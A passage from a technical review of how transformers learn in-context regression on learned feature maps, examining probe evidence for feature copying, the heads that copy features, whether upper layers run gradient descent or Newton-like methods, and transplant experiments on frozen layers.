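| Position ℓ | Content | Key | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | (−1, 4, −3) | −12 | 0 |
| 2 | y₁ | (−1, 6, −8) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | x₂ | (−1, 8, −15) | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | y₂ | (−1, 10, −24) | 0 | 0 |

The value matrix selects the entries that hold x₂, or Φ(x₂) once the network has computed the features, and the head adds them to the y₂-token, where those entries were zero. In the same head, the x₃-token attends to the y₂-token before it, but this has no effect because those entries are still zero at y-tokens when the head acts.

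A softmax can do this job almost as well as the ReLU. With the scores in the table, it would put a weight of 0.96 on position 3, and multiplying all the scores by a large enough constant would bring that weight as close to 1 as needed. Von Oswald and colleagues could not train their two-layer network with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, and had to put a softmax in the first layer. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a theory of how a single attention layer learns to copy from the preceding token, as this head does, and compares softmax with linear attention. It trains the layer on the copying task directly, so it leaves open whether training on regression would produce such a head.

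The copy takes one layer. After L + 2 layers, the prompt has this format:

| | xᵢ-token | yᵢ-token |
|---|---|---|
| Feature entries | Φ(xᵢ) | Φ(xᵢ) |
| Label entry | 0 | yᵢ |

In the two-example problem, the first y-token then holds (1, 0) and 2, the second holds (0, 2) and −2, and the token of the new input holds (3, 0) and 0. The task left for the rest of the network is ordinary linear regression.

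A transformer could also copy the raw xᵢ to the yᵢ-token before computing features. The MLP layers apply the same function at every token, so they could then compute Φ(xᵢ) at both tokens, giving the same format.

### What the probes find at the y-tokens

Guo and colleagues also fit linear probes for Φ(xᵢ) at the yᵢ-tokens. The probe error again falls through the lower layers and rises through the upper ones, but it reaches its minimum later, around layers 5 to 6, compared with layers 1 to 5 at the x-tokens, depending on the map's depth. The transformer trained on the four-layer map matches the construction best. Its probe error is lowest at layer 5 for the x-tokens and layer 6 for the y-tokens, and the linear fit seems to start at layer 7.

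Probes at y-tokens are in one respect easier to interpret than probes at x-tokens, because a y-token starts with only a label and a position. The task weights are as likely to be w as −w, so labels and features are uncorrelated across prompts, and at first a linear probe can do no better than predict the average feature vector. If the error falls well below the error of that prediction, attention has brought in information about xᵢ. If it falls below about 0.2, the y-token contains more than a copy of the raw input.

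Guo and colleagues use xᵢ itself as the layer-0 control for both kinds of token. The y-token has not yet received xᵢ at that point, so layer 0 in the plots does not show this starting point. The appendix's formula for the y-token error uses the probe and hidden state of the x-token. This must be a mistake, since it would make the two sets of curves identical.

We would expect this delay if the network computes the features at the x-token and then copies them to the y-token. Guo and colleagues see the same order in transformers trained on several feature maps at once. But a network that copied the raw input to the y-token and computed the features again there would also show a delay. Probing the y-tokens for xᵢ could help distinguish the two. The network probably computes the features twice if xᵢ becomes readable there a few layers before they do, and probably copies finished features if xᵢ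 never becomes readable. Guo and colleagues do not report such a probe.

The copying also happens later than in the construction, where it comes in the layer right after the features are ready. For entry-wise functions such as the square, the features are ready within two layers, but Guo and colleagues find the copying only in layers 4 to 6. The reason for the delay is unclear, but the training loss depends only on the final prediction, so a 12-layer network with a simple feature map does not need to copy early.

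Probe errors are higher at the y-tokens than at the x-tokens, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the copying seems to lose information. Since the transformers' risk is close to optimal, any loss must have little effect on the predictions. The network might, for instance, drop directions in which the features hardly vary.

Alternatively, the network may keep the information it needs in another form. Fitting the weights requires the product yᵢΦ(xᵢ), and the network may store part of it directly. Suppose the features are (1, 0) in two prompts, with a label of 2 in one and −2 in the other. The products are then (2, 0) and (−2, 0). No fixed linear readout maps both to (1, 0), so a probe for the features would fail even though the network held what it needed to fit the weights. Probing for yᵢΦ(xᵢ) at the y-tokens would test this.

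### Time series: two copies instead of one

Guo and colleagues also study a version of the task without separate labels. The prompt is a sequence of vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, and the transformer has to predict each vector from those before it. They point out that this is a little closer to language, where the next token usually depends on several earlier ones. The next vector is a linear function of features of the last k vectors:

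xᵢ₊₁ = WᵀΦ(x̄ᵢ) + σzᵢ, where x̄ᵢ = (xᵢ₋ₖ₊₁, …, xᵢ).

Here zᵢ is a vector of standard normal noise, and zeros stand in for vectors before the start of the sequence. Φ is a random MLP as before, except that its first matrix takes k vectors at once. Φ stays the same across sequences, while the D × d matrix W is new for each one. The best predictor is still ridge regression, but it now consists of d regressions on the same features, one for each entry of the next vector.

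The network has to copy twice. Computing Φ(x̄ᵢ) takes k vectors that are in k different tokens, so attention must first copy the k − 1 earlier vectors to token i. The regression version doesn't need this step.

The other copy happens after the network has computed the features. Each vector xᵢ is both an input for predicting xᵢ₊₁ and the label for the prediction made one step earlier. The features for that earlier prediction, Φ(x̄ᵢ₋₁), are at token i − 1, so the network copies them to token i to place them beside their label.

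Theorem 2 of the paper proves that a transformer can carry out the whole procedure. For the first copy, the construction uses one head per lag. The head for lag m gives position j the score

i(1 − (j − i + m)²),

which is positive only at j = i − m. A further head clears xᵢ from its old place. (One term of the printed key has the wrong sign. It should be −2mj instead of +2mj, which gives the score above.) The MLP part of the same layer then computes the first layer of Φ. After L + 1 layers, token i contains

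Φ(x̄ᵢ), 0, Φ(x̄ᵢ₋₁), xᵢ.

The last two form a complete training example, the first is the feature vector of the new input, and the zeros leave room for the prediction. Each token therefore holds both a training example and a new input whose label is to be predicted, whereas the regression prompts split these between y-tokens and x-tokens. The remaining layers perform the ridge regressions, and every entry of the result can be made as close as desired to the exact ridge prediction.

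The theorem needs a large network. It asks for max(3d, 5) heads per layer and a width of

max(2(k + 1), D)·d + 3(D + d) + 5.

In the main time-series experiment, k = 3, D = 80 and d = 20, so the theorem's construction would have 60 heads and a width of 1,905. The trained transformer has 8 heads and a width of 256. Most of the construction's width is used to store an estimate of W, which has 1,600 entries, at every token. The trained network is too narrow to store that estimate entry by entry, so it must use a more compact form or compute the prediction without storing W. It therefore cannot be a direct copy of the construction, even if its early layers match closely.

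### What a trained network copies

The trained transformers also come close to the Bayes-optimal risk on time series. Guo and colleagues vary the settings from a base of k = 3, L = 2, D = 80 and σ = 0.5, then from a second base with 20 features and noise of 0.1. In the second set of experiments, the noise level seems to affect the risk more than the number of features or past vectors.

To find the copies, they probe one transformer with k = 3, L = 2, D = 80 and σ = 0.5, so the features depend on the current vector and the two before it. The probe's target is the past vector multiplied by the block of Φ's first matrix that applies to it, because a linear probe cannot distinguish a copied vector from one that the network has already multiplied by a matrix. With 80 features, the first matrix has 80 rows and 60 orthonormal columns, so multiplying by any of its three blocks preserves lengths and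 the choice of target does not affect the error.

The previous vector xᵢ₋₁ is most readable at layer 3, and the one before it, xᵢ₋₂, is most readable at layer 4, with a slightly higher error. Guo and colleagues describe this order as expected, but it doesn't follow from their construction, which copies both vectors in the same layer.

In this run, layer 4 already seems to hold the unnormalised features, which is hard to reconcile with a network that computes Φ one layer at a time. If xᵢ₋₂ arrived only in the attention part of layer 4, that layer's MLP part alone would have to compute both layers of Φ, which a wide enough MLP part can approximate. Alternatively, much of xᵢ₋₂ may already have arrived by layer 3, since a vector can appear before the layer where its error is lowest.

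The probes also find the later copy. Φ(x̄ᵢ₋₁) becomes readable at token i, but feature vectors from two or more steps back do not. This is evidence against a network that gathers everything from the past at every token, and it matches the format in Theorem 2, where each token keeps only the one older feature vector that goes with its label.

However, part of the contrast would appear even without a second copy. With k = 3, Φ(x̄ᵢ₋₁) depends on xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₂ and xᵢ₋₃, and token i already has xᵢ₋₁ and xᵢ₋₂ from the first copy. Φ(x̄ᵢ₋₂) depends on xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₃ and xᵢ₋₄, and the token has only xᵢ₋₂. A probe should therefore predict Φ(x̄ᵢ₋₁) more accurately than Φ(x̄ᵢ₋₂). The fair baseline is a probe that predicts Φ(x̄ᵢ₋₁) from nonlinear functions of xᵢ₋₁ and xᵢ₋₂ alone, and only an error clearly below that baseline's would establish that the network copies the features themselves.

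Guo and colleagues repeated the probes on a transformer trained with 20 features instead of 80. The results are similar overall, except that the two past vectors no longer become most readable one after the other. They and the intermediate steps of Φ are all most readable after layer 4. Because each setting has only one transformer, we can't tell whether the number of features or chance in training caused the difference.

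### Which heads do the copying

The probes read only the output of whole layers. They can show that Φ(xᵢ) has reached the yᵢ-token by layer 6, but not which of a layer's eight heads copied it there, whether several heads each copied a part, or whether it came directly from the xᵢ-token. Guo and colleagues report neither attention patterns nor experiments with heads removed.

Other studies have found heads in trained networks that attend to the previous token. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) trains transformers to predict the next element of a sequence, which is close to the time-series task. In a 7-layer model, the first layer's attention, averaged over 2,048 sequences, falls only on the current and previous tokens, whatever the data. The paper calls this token binding and finds it across a range of next-token prediction tasks and architectures. Much like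 Guo and colleagues, it interprets the first layer as assembling a training set of inputs and outputs, to which later layers fit a model.

Such a head may also explain why xᵢ₋₁ appears a layer before xᵢ₋₂. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) examined an 8-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on sequences from finite automata. The heads in layers 2 and 3 both attend to the previous token. With two such heads in series, the first can copy xᵢ₋₁ into token i and xᵢ₋₂ into token i − 1, and the second can then copy xᵢ₋₂ from token i − 1 into token i. Token i would therefore receive xᵢ₋₂ one layer after xᵢ₋₁, as in the network with 80 features.

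Alternatively, a single layer can use one head per lag, as in Theorem 2. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) uses the same parallel design in a two-layer construction for predicting discrete sequences. The parallel design would make both vectors readable at the same layer, which is closer to the result with 20 features. The two networks may have learned different methods.

An intervention could show whether the network copies both lags in parallel or uses a relay. If we stop every token from attending to the token two places back, a parallel network would lose xᵢ₋₂, but a relay would still deliver it. If we instead remove the head that copies xᵢ₋₁ in layer 3, the parallel network would lose only xᵢ₋₁, while the relay would lose both vectors.

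*How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* (2024) pruned heads from transformers trained on a related task, sparse linear regression, where only a few entries of the input affect the label. Every head in the first layer was crucial, while each later layer relied mainly on one. The paper suggests that the first layer prepares the examples and the later layers run an iterative fitting method on them, and it compares this with the two stages that Guo and colleagues describe.

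A head can be essential for reasons other than copying, so pruning alone does not identify a copying head. In the feature-map transformers, one would want to remove a head that attends from y-tokens to the preceding x-tokens and check both the risk and the features at the y-tokens. If it is the copying head, the features should become unreadable at the y-tokens and the predictions should get worse, while the features at the x-tokens in that layer should stay the same.

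## Upper layers: fitting the linear model

After the copying step, the upper layers only have to do linear regression. We want to know which estimator they approximate and which algorithm they use to do so. The near-optimal risk largely settles the estimator, since it means that the network's predictions are close to those of the feature-ridge predictor on prompts like those used in training. Ordinary least squares on the same features, which Guo and colleagues plot for comparison, behaves quite differently when there are 20 features and about 20 examples. The examples then barely determine the weights, so a little label noise causes very large errors.

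The algorithm the upper layers use is much less clear. Guo and colleagues prove that a transformer can reach the ridge prediction by gradient descent, and they write that gradient descent happens in the later layers of one group of trained networks. But they also list the mechanism of the linear part as an open question.

### One gradient step in three attention heads

In the construction, every x-token keeps its own running estimate of the task weights. When the fitting starts, the xᵢ-token holds φᵢ (short for Φ(xᵢ), as before), an empty entry for the prediction, an estimate wᵢ that is still zero, and its position numbers. The yⱼ-token holds φⱼ and yⱼ. One gradient step adds to wᵢ a multiple of

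−Σⱼ (⟨wᵢ, φⱼ⟩ − yⱼ) φⱼ,

where j runs over the i − 1 past examples. Attention suits this sum well. If the query contains wᵢ and the key contains φⱼ and yⱼ, their inner product can be the residual ⟨wᵢ, φⱼ⟩ − yⱼ, and the value can supply φⱼ.

The construction replaces the softmax with a ReLU, which would set every negative residual to zero. Guo and colleagues avoid this with two heads whose values have opposite signs. One computes the residual plus an offset, and the other computes only the offset. The offset is R(3i − 3j − 1), where R is at least as large as any label or prediction. For past examples, the offset is large enough that both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, and it cancels when the layer adds the two heads. For the current input, where j = i, the offset is −R and both heads output zero. Because φⱼ is now in two tokens, the heads collect half of ⟨wᵢ, φⱼ⟩ at the xⱼ-token and the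 other half, together with the label, at the yⱼ-token.

In the two-example problem, the token of the new input can attend to five tokens, so the layer divides the sum by 5. A value scale of η = 1.25 then gives a step size of 0.25. The estimate starts at (0, 0). The two y-tokens contribute (2, 0) and (0, −4), so the new estimate is 0.25 × (2, −4) = (0.5, −1). In the next layer, the first example's x-token contributes 0.25 and its y-token contributes 0.25 − 2 = −1.75, which sum to the correct residual of −1.5.

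The third head applies the ridge penalty by subtracting a small multiple of wᵢ from wᵢ. With the key printed in the preprint, the head's score is never positive, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the penalty disappears. The key (−1/2, 1 + ℓ/2, −(1 + ℓ)/2) at position ℓ gives the score that the proof needs.

A simpler third head would also give every position its optimal penalty, which the theorem's single λ cannot do. The head's score would be 1 at its own token and at most 0 elsewhere. After division by 2i − 1, the number of visible tokens, the three heads together would take a gradient step on the summed loss, for which the optimal penalty is σ²/τ² at every position.

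The model needs a separate estimate at each x-token because of the causal mask. Guo et al. point out that the earlier constructions by von Oswald et al. and Bai et al. predict only at the last token and let every token attend to every other. A decoder that predicts at every x-token has to solve 41 regression problems at once, each on a different number of examples. The first example's residual is different in each problem, so its token cannot store one residual for all of them.

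The full network copies the features, applies the same gradient layer T times and ends with a prediction layer. This layer uses two more heads and the same offset trick to compute ⟨wᵢ, φᵢ⟩ and write it into the empty entry. The MLPs do nothing during the fitting.

### Why some weights take longer than others

In the two-example problem without noise, the summed loss is

½(w₁ − 2)² + ½(2w₂ + 2)².

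Its gradient is (w₁ − 2, 4w₂ + 4). With a step size of 0.25, the second weight reaches −1 after one step and stays there. The first weight moves a quarter of the remaining distance to 2 at each step, so after t steps it is 2(1 − 0.75ᵗ). The predictions at the new input are 1.5, 2.63, 3.47 and so on, approaching 6, and the error first drops below 0.01 at step 23.

The loss is four times as curved along the second weight as along the first. A larger step would speed up the first weight, but the second no longer converges at step sizes of 0.5 or more. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, called the condition number, determines how slow gradient descent is. If the second example had features (0, 10) instead of (0, 2), the condition number would be 100. The step size would have to stay below 0.02, and at 0.01 the first weight would need 459 steps to close 99% of its gap.

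Stopping gradient descent early has an effect similar to a ridge penalty, which makes the estimator and the algorithm harder to separate. After six steps without a penalty, the weights are (1.64, −1). Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25, which is optimal for σ = 0.5, gives (1.6, −0.94). A network with too few layers to converge could therefore resemble ridge regression without computing a penalty. Such a network matches ridge regression less well when there is little noise. At σ = 0.1, the optimal first weight is 1.98, which gradient descent takes about 16 steps to reach.

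### How many layers the proof requires

The theorem of Guo and colleagues gives the depth of the fitting part as

3κ·log(B_Φ·B_w / 2ε) + 2, where κ = 1 + B_Φ²/λ,

with the first term rounded up. B_Φ is the largest length of a feature vector, B_w is twice the largest length of a fitted weight vector, and ε is the allowed error in the prediction. The factor κ is an upper limit on the condition number. The two extra layers do the copying and the prediction.

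In the experiments, B_Φ is 1. Setting B_w to 10 allows fitted weight vectors up to length 5, slightly above the typical length of 4.5 for 20 weights. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, κ is 101 and the formula gives about 1,900 layers. Correcting the penalty for 40 examples lowers λ to 0.00025, which raises κ to 4,001 and the number of layers to about 75,000. The trained networks have 12 layers, some of which compute and copy features.

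Part of this gap comes from a loose proof. Guo and colleagues use a convergence result for general convex functions, but for a quadratic loss the same argument works with half as many steps. The bound also covers the worst case, in which nearly all feature vectors point the same way and the examples give almost no information about some other direction. Convergence is slow only along directions about which the examples give a little information. If they give none, there is nothing to fit along that direction, because the estimate starts at zero and moves only along feature vectors.

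The construction also uses the same step size in every layer, which a trained network need not do. In the two-example problem, a step of size 1 followed by one of size 0.25 gives the exact answer: the first takes the weights to (2, −4), and the second takes them to (2, −1). These sizes suit that prompt's curvatures, though, and training has to set the step sizes for all prompts. So the depth bound is good evidence that the trained networks are not copies of the construction, but it is not evidence against iterative fitting in general.

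### The probe for the ridge prediction

To follow the fitting in trained networks, Guo and colleagues train a linear probe at each layer to predict the feature-ridge prediction from the hidden state at the xᵢ-token. The probe error falls steadily from layer to layer. The fitting seems to start at layer 7 for the four-layer map, right after the copying, and at layer 8 for maps with 8, 12 or 16 layers.

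This probe has a clearer baseline than the feature probe. Because w and −w are equally likely, a probe on the raw input can do no better than predict zero, which gives an error of 1. If the error at some layer is below 1, information from the labels has reached the probed token.

The steady fall in probe error is much less informative about the algorithm. The network's output is a linear readout of the last hidden state and nearly equals the ridge prediction, so the error has to be close to zero at the last layer. Any method that builds up the answer gradually would make the error fall, whether it takes gradient steps, refines an inverse matrix or adds the contributions of a few examples at a time.

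Strictly speaking, Guo and colleagues' construction implies a different curve, although they regard the fall as consistent with it. Until its last layer, the hand-built network holds the estimate wᵢ and the features φᵢ in separate entries, and the prediction is their product. A linear probe can't multiply them, so at best it can apply wᵢ to the average feature vector, which for a two-layer map would leave an error of roughly one half. The curve would level off there and then drop to zero in the last layer.

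A gradual fall in error from layer to layer suggests that the trained networks update the prediction itself at each step. Each layer could compare φᵢ with the features of past examples and add a correction to the current prediction, in line with the kernel formula for ridge regression. Alternatively, the MLPs could approximate the product of weights and features in every layer. A probe for the fitted weights at the x-tokens could help distinguish these possibilities, but Guo and colleagues do not report one.

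### Gradient descent and preconditioned gradient descent

Most of what researchers know about the algorithm comes from plain linear regression, where the inputs are the features. The evidence that the algorithm is gradient descent comes mainly from constructions and very small networks. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) explains that attention suits gradient descent because it multiplies inputs with one another, and gradient descent requires these products. Solving for a weight also requires a division, which attention does not provide directly, but gradient descent replaces it with repeated multiplication and addition. In the two-example problem, 0.25·(1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) adds up to 1, the inverse of the first curvature.

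One gradient step per layer is too slow to explain the accuracy of deeper networks, even with ideal step sizes. In noise-free linear regression with as many examples as dimensions and inputs that vary equally in all directions, a calculation with orthogonal polynomials shows that, for large dimensions, T gradient steps leave at least 1/(T + 1) of the initial error, however well one chooses the step sizes in advance. For twelve steps, this is about 0.08. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.02 with 20 examples in 20 dimensions, which gradient descent would need roughly 50 steps to reach. These numbers are approximate because the dimension is only 20, but the gap is too wide for the approximation to explain.

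The most common refinement is preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix, the preconditioner, before each step. This shortens the step in directions of high curvature and lengthens it in the others. In the two-example problem, multiplying by the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1/4 solves the regression in one step. The main result is by Ahn and colleagues (2023), as summarised in Ott's *Context Collapse* (2025). They showed that a single layer of a simplified transformer with linear attention, with optimal parameters, performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent. The preconditioner is part of the trained parameters and reflects the statistics of the tasks, such as the covariance of the inputs. With several layers, each can perform one such step.

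The best preconditioner can do more than rescale the gradient. Ott analyses a two-layer linear transformer in two dimensions whose layers share parameters. With fewer than 15 examples, the best preconditioner is diagonal. With 15 or more, it also has a skew-symmetric part, which rotates the gradient, so the optimal network departs from standard gradient descent even in this small case. The transformers of Guo and colleagues do not share parameters between layers, so the result does not directly apply to them.

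A stored preconditioner should be especially useful for a fixed feature map. Leaky-ReLU features have a large common component, and the loss is on average roughly 18 times as curved along it as along the other directions for a two-layer map, and nearly 40 times for a four-layer map. Because Φ is the same in every prompt, the network can learn during training to correct for this imbalance. It can't store a correction for chance differences between the examples in different prompts, which alone are enough to slow gradient descent. The limit of 1/(T + 1) applies to inputs that are already evenly spread, where a fixed preconditioner has nothing left to correct.

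A network that takes one preconditioned step in each of six layers left for fitting would have a risk of at least 0.15 with 20 evenly spread features, 20 examples and σ = 0.1. The optimal risk is about 0.11. This gap should be visible in the risk curves of Guo and colleagues, but they report that the network matches the optimal risk. One step per layer is therefore unlikely, though real features are not evenly spread and fitting may start before the copying is complete.

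### Newton-like methods

The strongest evidence for a faster algorithm comes from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They compare trained transformers with Newton's iteration for inverting a matrix. Let S be FᵀF, where the rows of F are the feature vectors (here simply the inputs), and let M be a guess at the inverse of S. Each iteration replaces M with

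2M − MSM,

and the weights are MFᵀy. If M is off by a fraction e along some direction, the new M is off by e². Gradient descent multiplies the error by a constant at every step, whereas this method squares it.

Starting from M = 0.25·I, where I is the identity matrix, the two methods make these predictions in the two-example problem:

| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|
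| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 3 | 3.47 | 4.10 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 5.40 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 5.94 |
| 6 | 4.93 | 6.00 |

Here, each additional Newton iteration doubles the equivalent number of gradient descent steps, and the sixth row corresponds to 32 steps.

Fu and colleagues use the same kind of network as Guo and colleagues, trained on noise-free linear regression in 20 dimensions with up to 40 examples. They freeze the network and train a new linear readout after each layer, which gives 12 predictions for every prompt. For each layer, they look for the number of gradient steps or Newton iterations whose errors across the prompt are most similar to that layer's.

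From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponds to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grows exponentially with depth, and some layers make as much progress as hundreds of steps. This comparison is much stricter than checking whether probe error falls with depth, because a candidate algorithm has to match the network's predictions at each stage and at a consistent rate.

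In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues make the inputs vary 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half. Gradient descent now needs about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still matches 21 Newton iterations, the same number as with evenly spread inputs. The directions are chosen anew for each prompt, so no preconditioner stored in the parameters could correct for the uneven spread.

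Fu and colleagues conclude only that transformers approximate some second-order method, one that uses curvature information, not that they run this particular iteration. BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the curvature as it goes, also matches the layers at a steady rate. Conjugate gradients and limited-memory BFGS, which use less curvature information, converge more slowly than the transformer.

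They also prove that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers: three to set up, one per iteration and five to read out the prediction. This construction needs far fewer layers than the gradient one, but it doesn't describe the trained network either. With 12 layers it could perform only four iterations, while the trained network matches 21. The proof also lets every token attend to every other, which the trained network's causal mask rules out.

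Fu and colleagues also varied the width of the hidden states, which gives a clue about what the network stores. With one head per layer, a width of 32 was enough to match least squares in 20 dimensions, while smaller widths failed. An estimate of the inverse matrix has 400 entries, too many for a single token to store individually. Even an input and a weight vector would need 40 entries if stored separately. The Newton construction by Fu and colleagues stores only the matrix's product with each token's input, but that also needs about 40 entries, so the narrow network must use something more compact.

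The evidence has gaps. The readouts after each layer come from trained probes, and Fu and colleagues compare outputs without intervening on the network, so a different algorithm that converges at the same rate would match equally well. Their main results also use noiseless labels. With noise, the network needs less precision, and the candidate algorithms have less room to differ before they reach the same answer.

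### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Part of the disagreement is about whether to name the method that deep networks use "improved gradient descent" or "a second-order method". Von Oswald and colleagues had already found that deeper networks improve on plain gradient descent through what they call curvature correction, in which each layer takes a gradient step and also rescales the inputs so that the next layer's problem is better conditioned. In the two-example problem, multiplying every feature vector by I − 0.1·S turns (1, 0) into (0.9, 0) and (0, 2) into (0, 1.2), which lowers the condition number from 4 to about 1.8. The new input's features go from (3, 0) to (2.7, 0), and the correct prediction is still 6. Fu and colleagues note that later work found a variant of gradient descent that can imitate Newton's iteration and reach second-order convergence rates. The evidence from deep networks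 is, however, against plain gradient descent at one step per layer.

Recent papers often still describe the solver as gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* sums up earlier work as finding that the solver is "basically the gradient descent algorithm". *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* repeats this with one exception, a construction by Akyürek and colleagues that uses the Sherman–Morrison formula. This formula gives the exact new inverse matrix after each example is added. With a penalty of 0.25, the first example in the two-example problem changes the first entry of the inverse from 4 to 0.8, and multiplying by the label 2 gives the correct ridge weight of 1.6. Each update depends on the previous one, so 40 examples would take 40 layers at one update per layer, which again is too many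 for the trained networks.

These summaries and newer existence proofs are better guides to what transformers can do than to what large ones learn to do. For example, *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) still uses one attention layer for each approximate gradient step. This simplifies the proof, because standard theory covers gradient descent with a small error in each step, but it is not evidence of what transformers learn in training.

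Nobody seems to have settled which algorithm the upper layers use when there is a feature map. Fu and colleagues' comparison would be easy to repeat on the networks of Guo and colleagues, by running each candidate algorithm on the true features and matching it to the layers after the copying. The result may differ from the one for plain regression. Some of the 12 layers compute features, the labels usually contain noise, and a fixed feature map creates a fixed imbalance that a stored preconditioner can remove. All three differences make a simpler algorithm more competitive than it was in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

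Two transformers with the same near-optimal risk may fit the weights in different ways, at least on unusual prompts. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2024 study of adversarial attacks on in-context linear regression, in which the attacker alters the prompt to cause a wrong prediction. If a transformer ran a classical algorithm, an attack designed for one should also work on the other. The study found that attacks transfer poorly between transformers and classical algorithms, and also between transformers trained from different random seeds.

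## Testing the upper layers on their own

So far, the evidence about the upper layers comes from probes and from comparing predictions. Guo and colleagues also test these layers more directly by removing the lower layers of a trained transformer and giving the upper ones plain linear regression problems, which the network never saw in training. If the upper layers can fit a linear model to whatever vectors the lower layers supply, they should be able to solve these problems.

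The upper layers are hard to test alone because of their input format. Layer 5 has only received hidden states from layer 4, which represent features and labels along whatever directions training produced. Guo and colleagues therefore train a small new input layer that converts the problem into a form the frozen layers can use. The more of the computation this new layer does itself, the less the experiment shows about the upper layers.

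### The transplant step by step

The experiment starts from the transformer trained on a three-layer map with 20 features and noise of 0.1. Inputs also have 20 entries, so a raw input can take the place of a feature vector. Guo and colleagues cut after layer 4, where the probes found this map's features most readable. They keep layers 5 to 12 and the original read-out, the linear map that turns the last hidden state into a prediction, and freeze both. The labels of the new problem are

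yᵢ = ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + σzᵢ,

with a new w for every prompt. They then train only the input layer, with the same loss and training method as for the original network, and compare three kinds of input layer.

The linear layer multiplies (xᵢ, 0) by a 256 × 21 matrix W at each x-token, and (0, yᵢ) by the same matrix at each y-token. The linear-copy layer differs only at the y-tokens, where it multiplies (xᵢ, yᵢ) by W, so each y-token already includes the input that goes with its label. The third option uses the usual prompt format, maps every token to width 256 and applies one complete transformer block, with attention, an MLP and layer normalisation.

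When the features of the two-example problem are used as raw inputs, the linear layer turns the first example, (1, 0) with label 2, into the tokens W(1, 0, 0) and W(0, 0, 2). The linear-copy layer turns it into W(1, 0, 0) and W(1, 0, 2). In both cases, the frozen layers still have to compute the linear model's weights.

The block is a much more powerful translator than the other two. Unlike a matrix applied to each token, it can move information between tokens and compute nonlinear functions. In the standard GPT-2 layout it has about 790,000 parameters, compared with 5,376 for the matrix and about 6.3 million for the eight frozen layers.

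### Results and the scale of the labels

With the block in front, the frozen layers come close to the risk of optimal ridge regression. With either linear layer, they do reasonably well but fall short of the optimum, and the linear-copy layer does slightly better. The one-layer transformer that Guo and colleagues trained from scratch on the same problem stays at a risk of about 1.01, the error of always predicting zero.

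The risk of 1.01 doesn't fit the problem as the paper describes it. With 20 standard normal inputs and 20 standard normal weights, the noise-free labels would have a variance of 20, and always predicting zero would give a risk of 20.01. A risk of 1.01 means that their variance is 1. Dividing the squared error by the dimension, as Garg and colleagues do, would give 1.0005, so Guo and colleagues more likely rescaled the inputs or the weights. The plot for a repeat with noise of 0.5 also suggests this, since its vertical scale runs from 0.2 to 1.4, which fits a trivial risk of 1.25 and a noise floor of 0.25. The printed formula has no scaling factor, but the code released with the paper should show where it enters.

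The scaling affects how hard the test is for the frozen layers. Labels with variance 1 are as large as those in the original training, and once the inputs are rescaled to a typical length of 1, the best ridge penalty is also the same. With a variance of 20, typical labels would have been about 4.5 times as large as in training.

Near-optimal risk requires a far more precise fit when the noise is low. At noise 0.1, the optimal risk falls from 1.01 with no examples to about 0.02 with 40. At noise 0.5, it falls only from 1.25 to about 0.43. Guo and colleagues report much the same outcome at both levels, but the low-noise run is the stricter test. The run at noise 0.5 uses a different transformer, trained at that noise level, so the finding comes from two networks.

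### How much the new input layer does

Guo and colleagues argue that the upper layers do most of the in-context learning, since the block performs so badly alone. The one-layer control does rule out one alternative, that the block computes the prediction itself and the frozen layers only carry it to the read-out. This is possible in principle because each layer adds to the hidden state, but the block would then also predict well on its own.

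But a block that fails on its own can still be essential to the full network. A single attention layer can't solve prompts in this format, but as the first of nine layers, the block can put each input beside its label so that the other eight can do the fitting. The first layer of von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer network has the same role, and the network needs it even though that layer would score no better than chance by itself.

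The linear layers give higher risk but are in some ways better evidence, because they can't match inputs with labels across tokens or fit weights. If the risk with the plain linear layer falls as examples accumulate, the frozen layers must be doing both the copying and the fitting. This is plausible, since the probe results suggest that some of the copying happens after the cut, and it would explain why copying in advance helps only slightly.

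The shortfall of the linear layers doesn't show that the frozen layers fit imprecisely. The formulas for both linear layers contain no position information and no constant term. If the code adds neither, a frozen head that finds the preceding token by its position has little information for locating it.

Layer normalisation would make this worse. GPT-2 rescales each hidden state to a standard size before an attention or MLP part processes it. If a y-token holds only a fixed vector multiplied by y, the rescaling preserves only the sign of y, so layer 5 cannot distinguish a label of 2 from a label of 20. Later layers can recover the size only after layer 5 has added something else to the token. In the linear-copy format, the rescaling preserves the ratio of the label to the input, which may be the real reason for the format's small advantage.

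The Gaussian inputs also differ in direction from the feature vectors in the original training, which had almost no negative part because Φ ends in a leaky ReLU. Gaussian inputs point in all directions, and a matrix without a constant term can't change that, but a block can shift and reshape them. The block's advantage may therefore come from copying, from a better range of inputs, or just from having a constant term and positional information. Adding those two to the linear layers would be an easy way to test the last explanation.

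Guo and colleagues tried initialising the block with random weights and with the weights of layer 4 of the transformer, and it made no difference. So the result doesn't depend on anything the block inherits from the original network. However, this randomises the part they then train. They report no run with random weights in the frozen part or with a different cut.

### What random frozen layers can do

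Frozen layers with random weights can be useful for several tasks, so success on those tasks need not come from what the upper layers learned. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the layers of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings (the vectors for each token and position) and the read-out. With two layers and a width of 1,024, these networks solved four algorithmic tasks perfectly. The table gives median accuracy over ten random starts.

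| Task | Embeddings and read-out trained, width 1,024 | Embeddings and read-out trained, width 16 | Only embeddings trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
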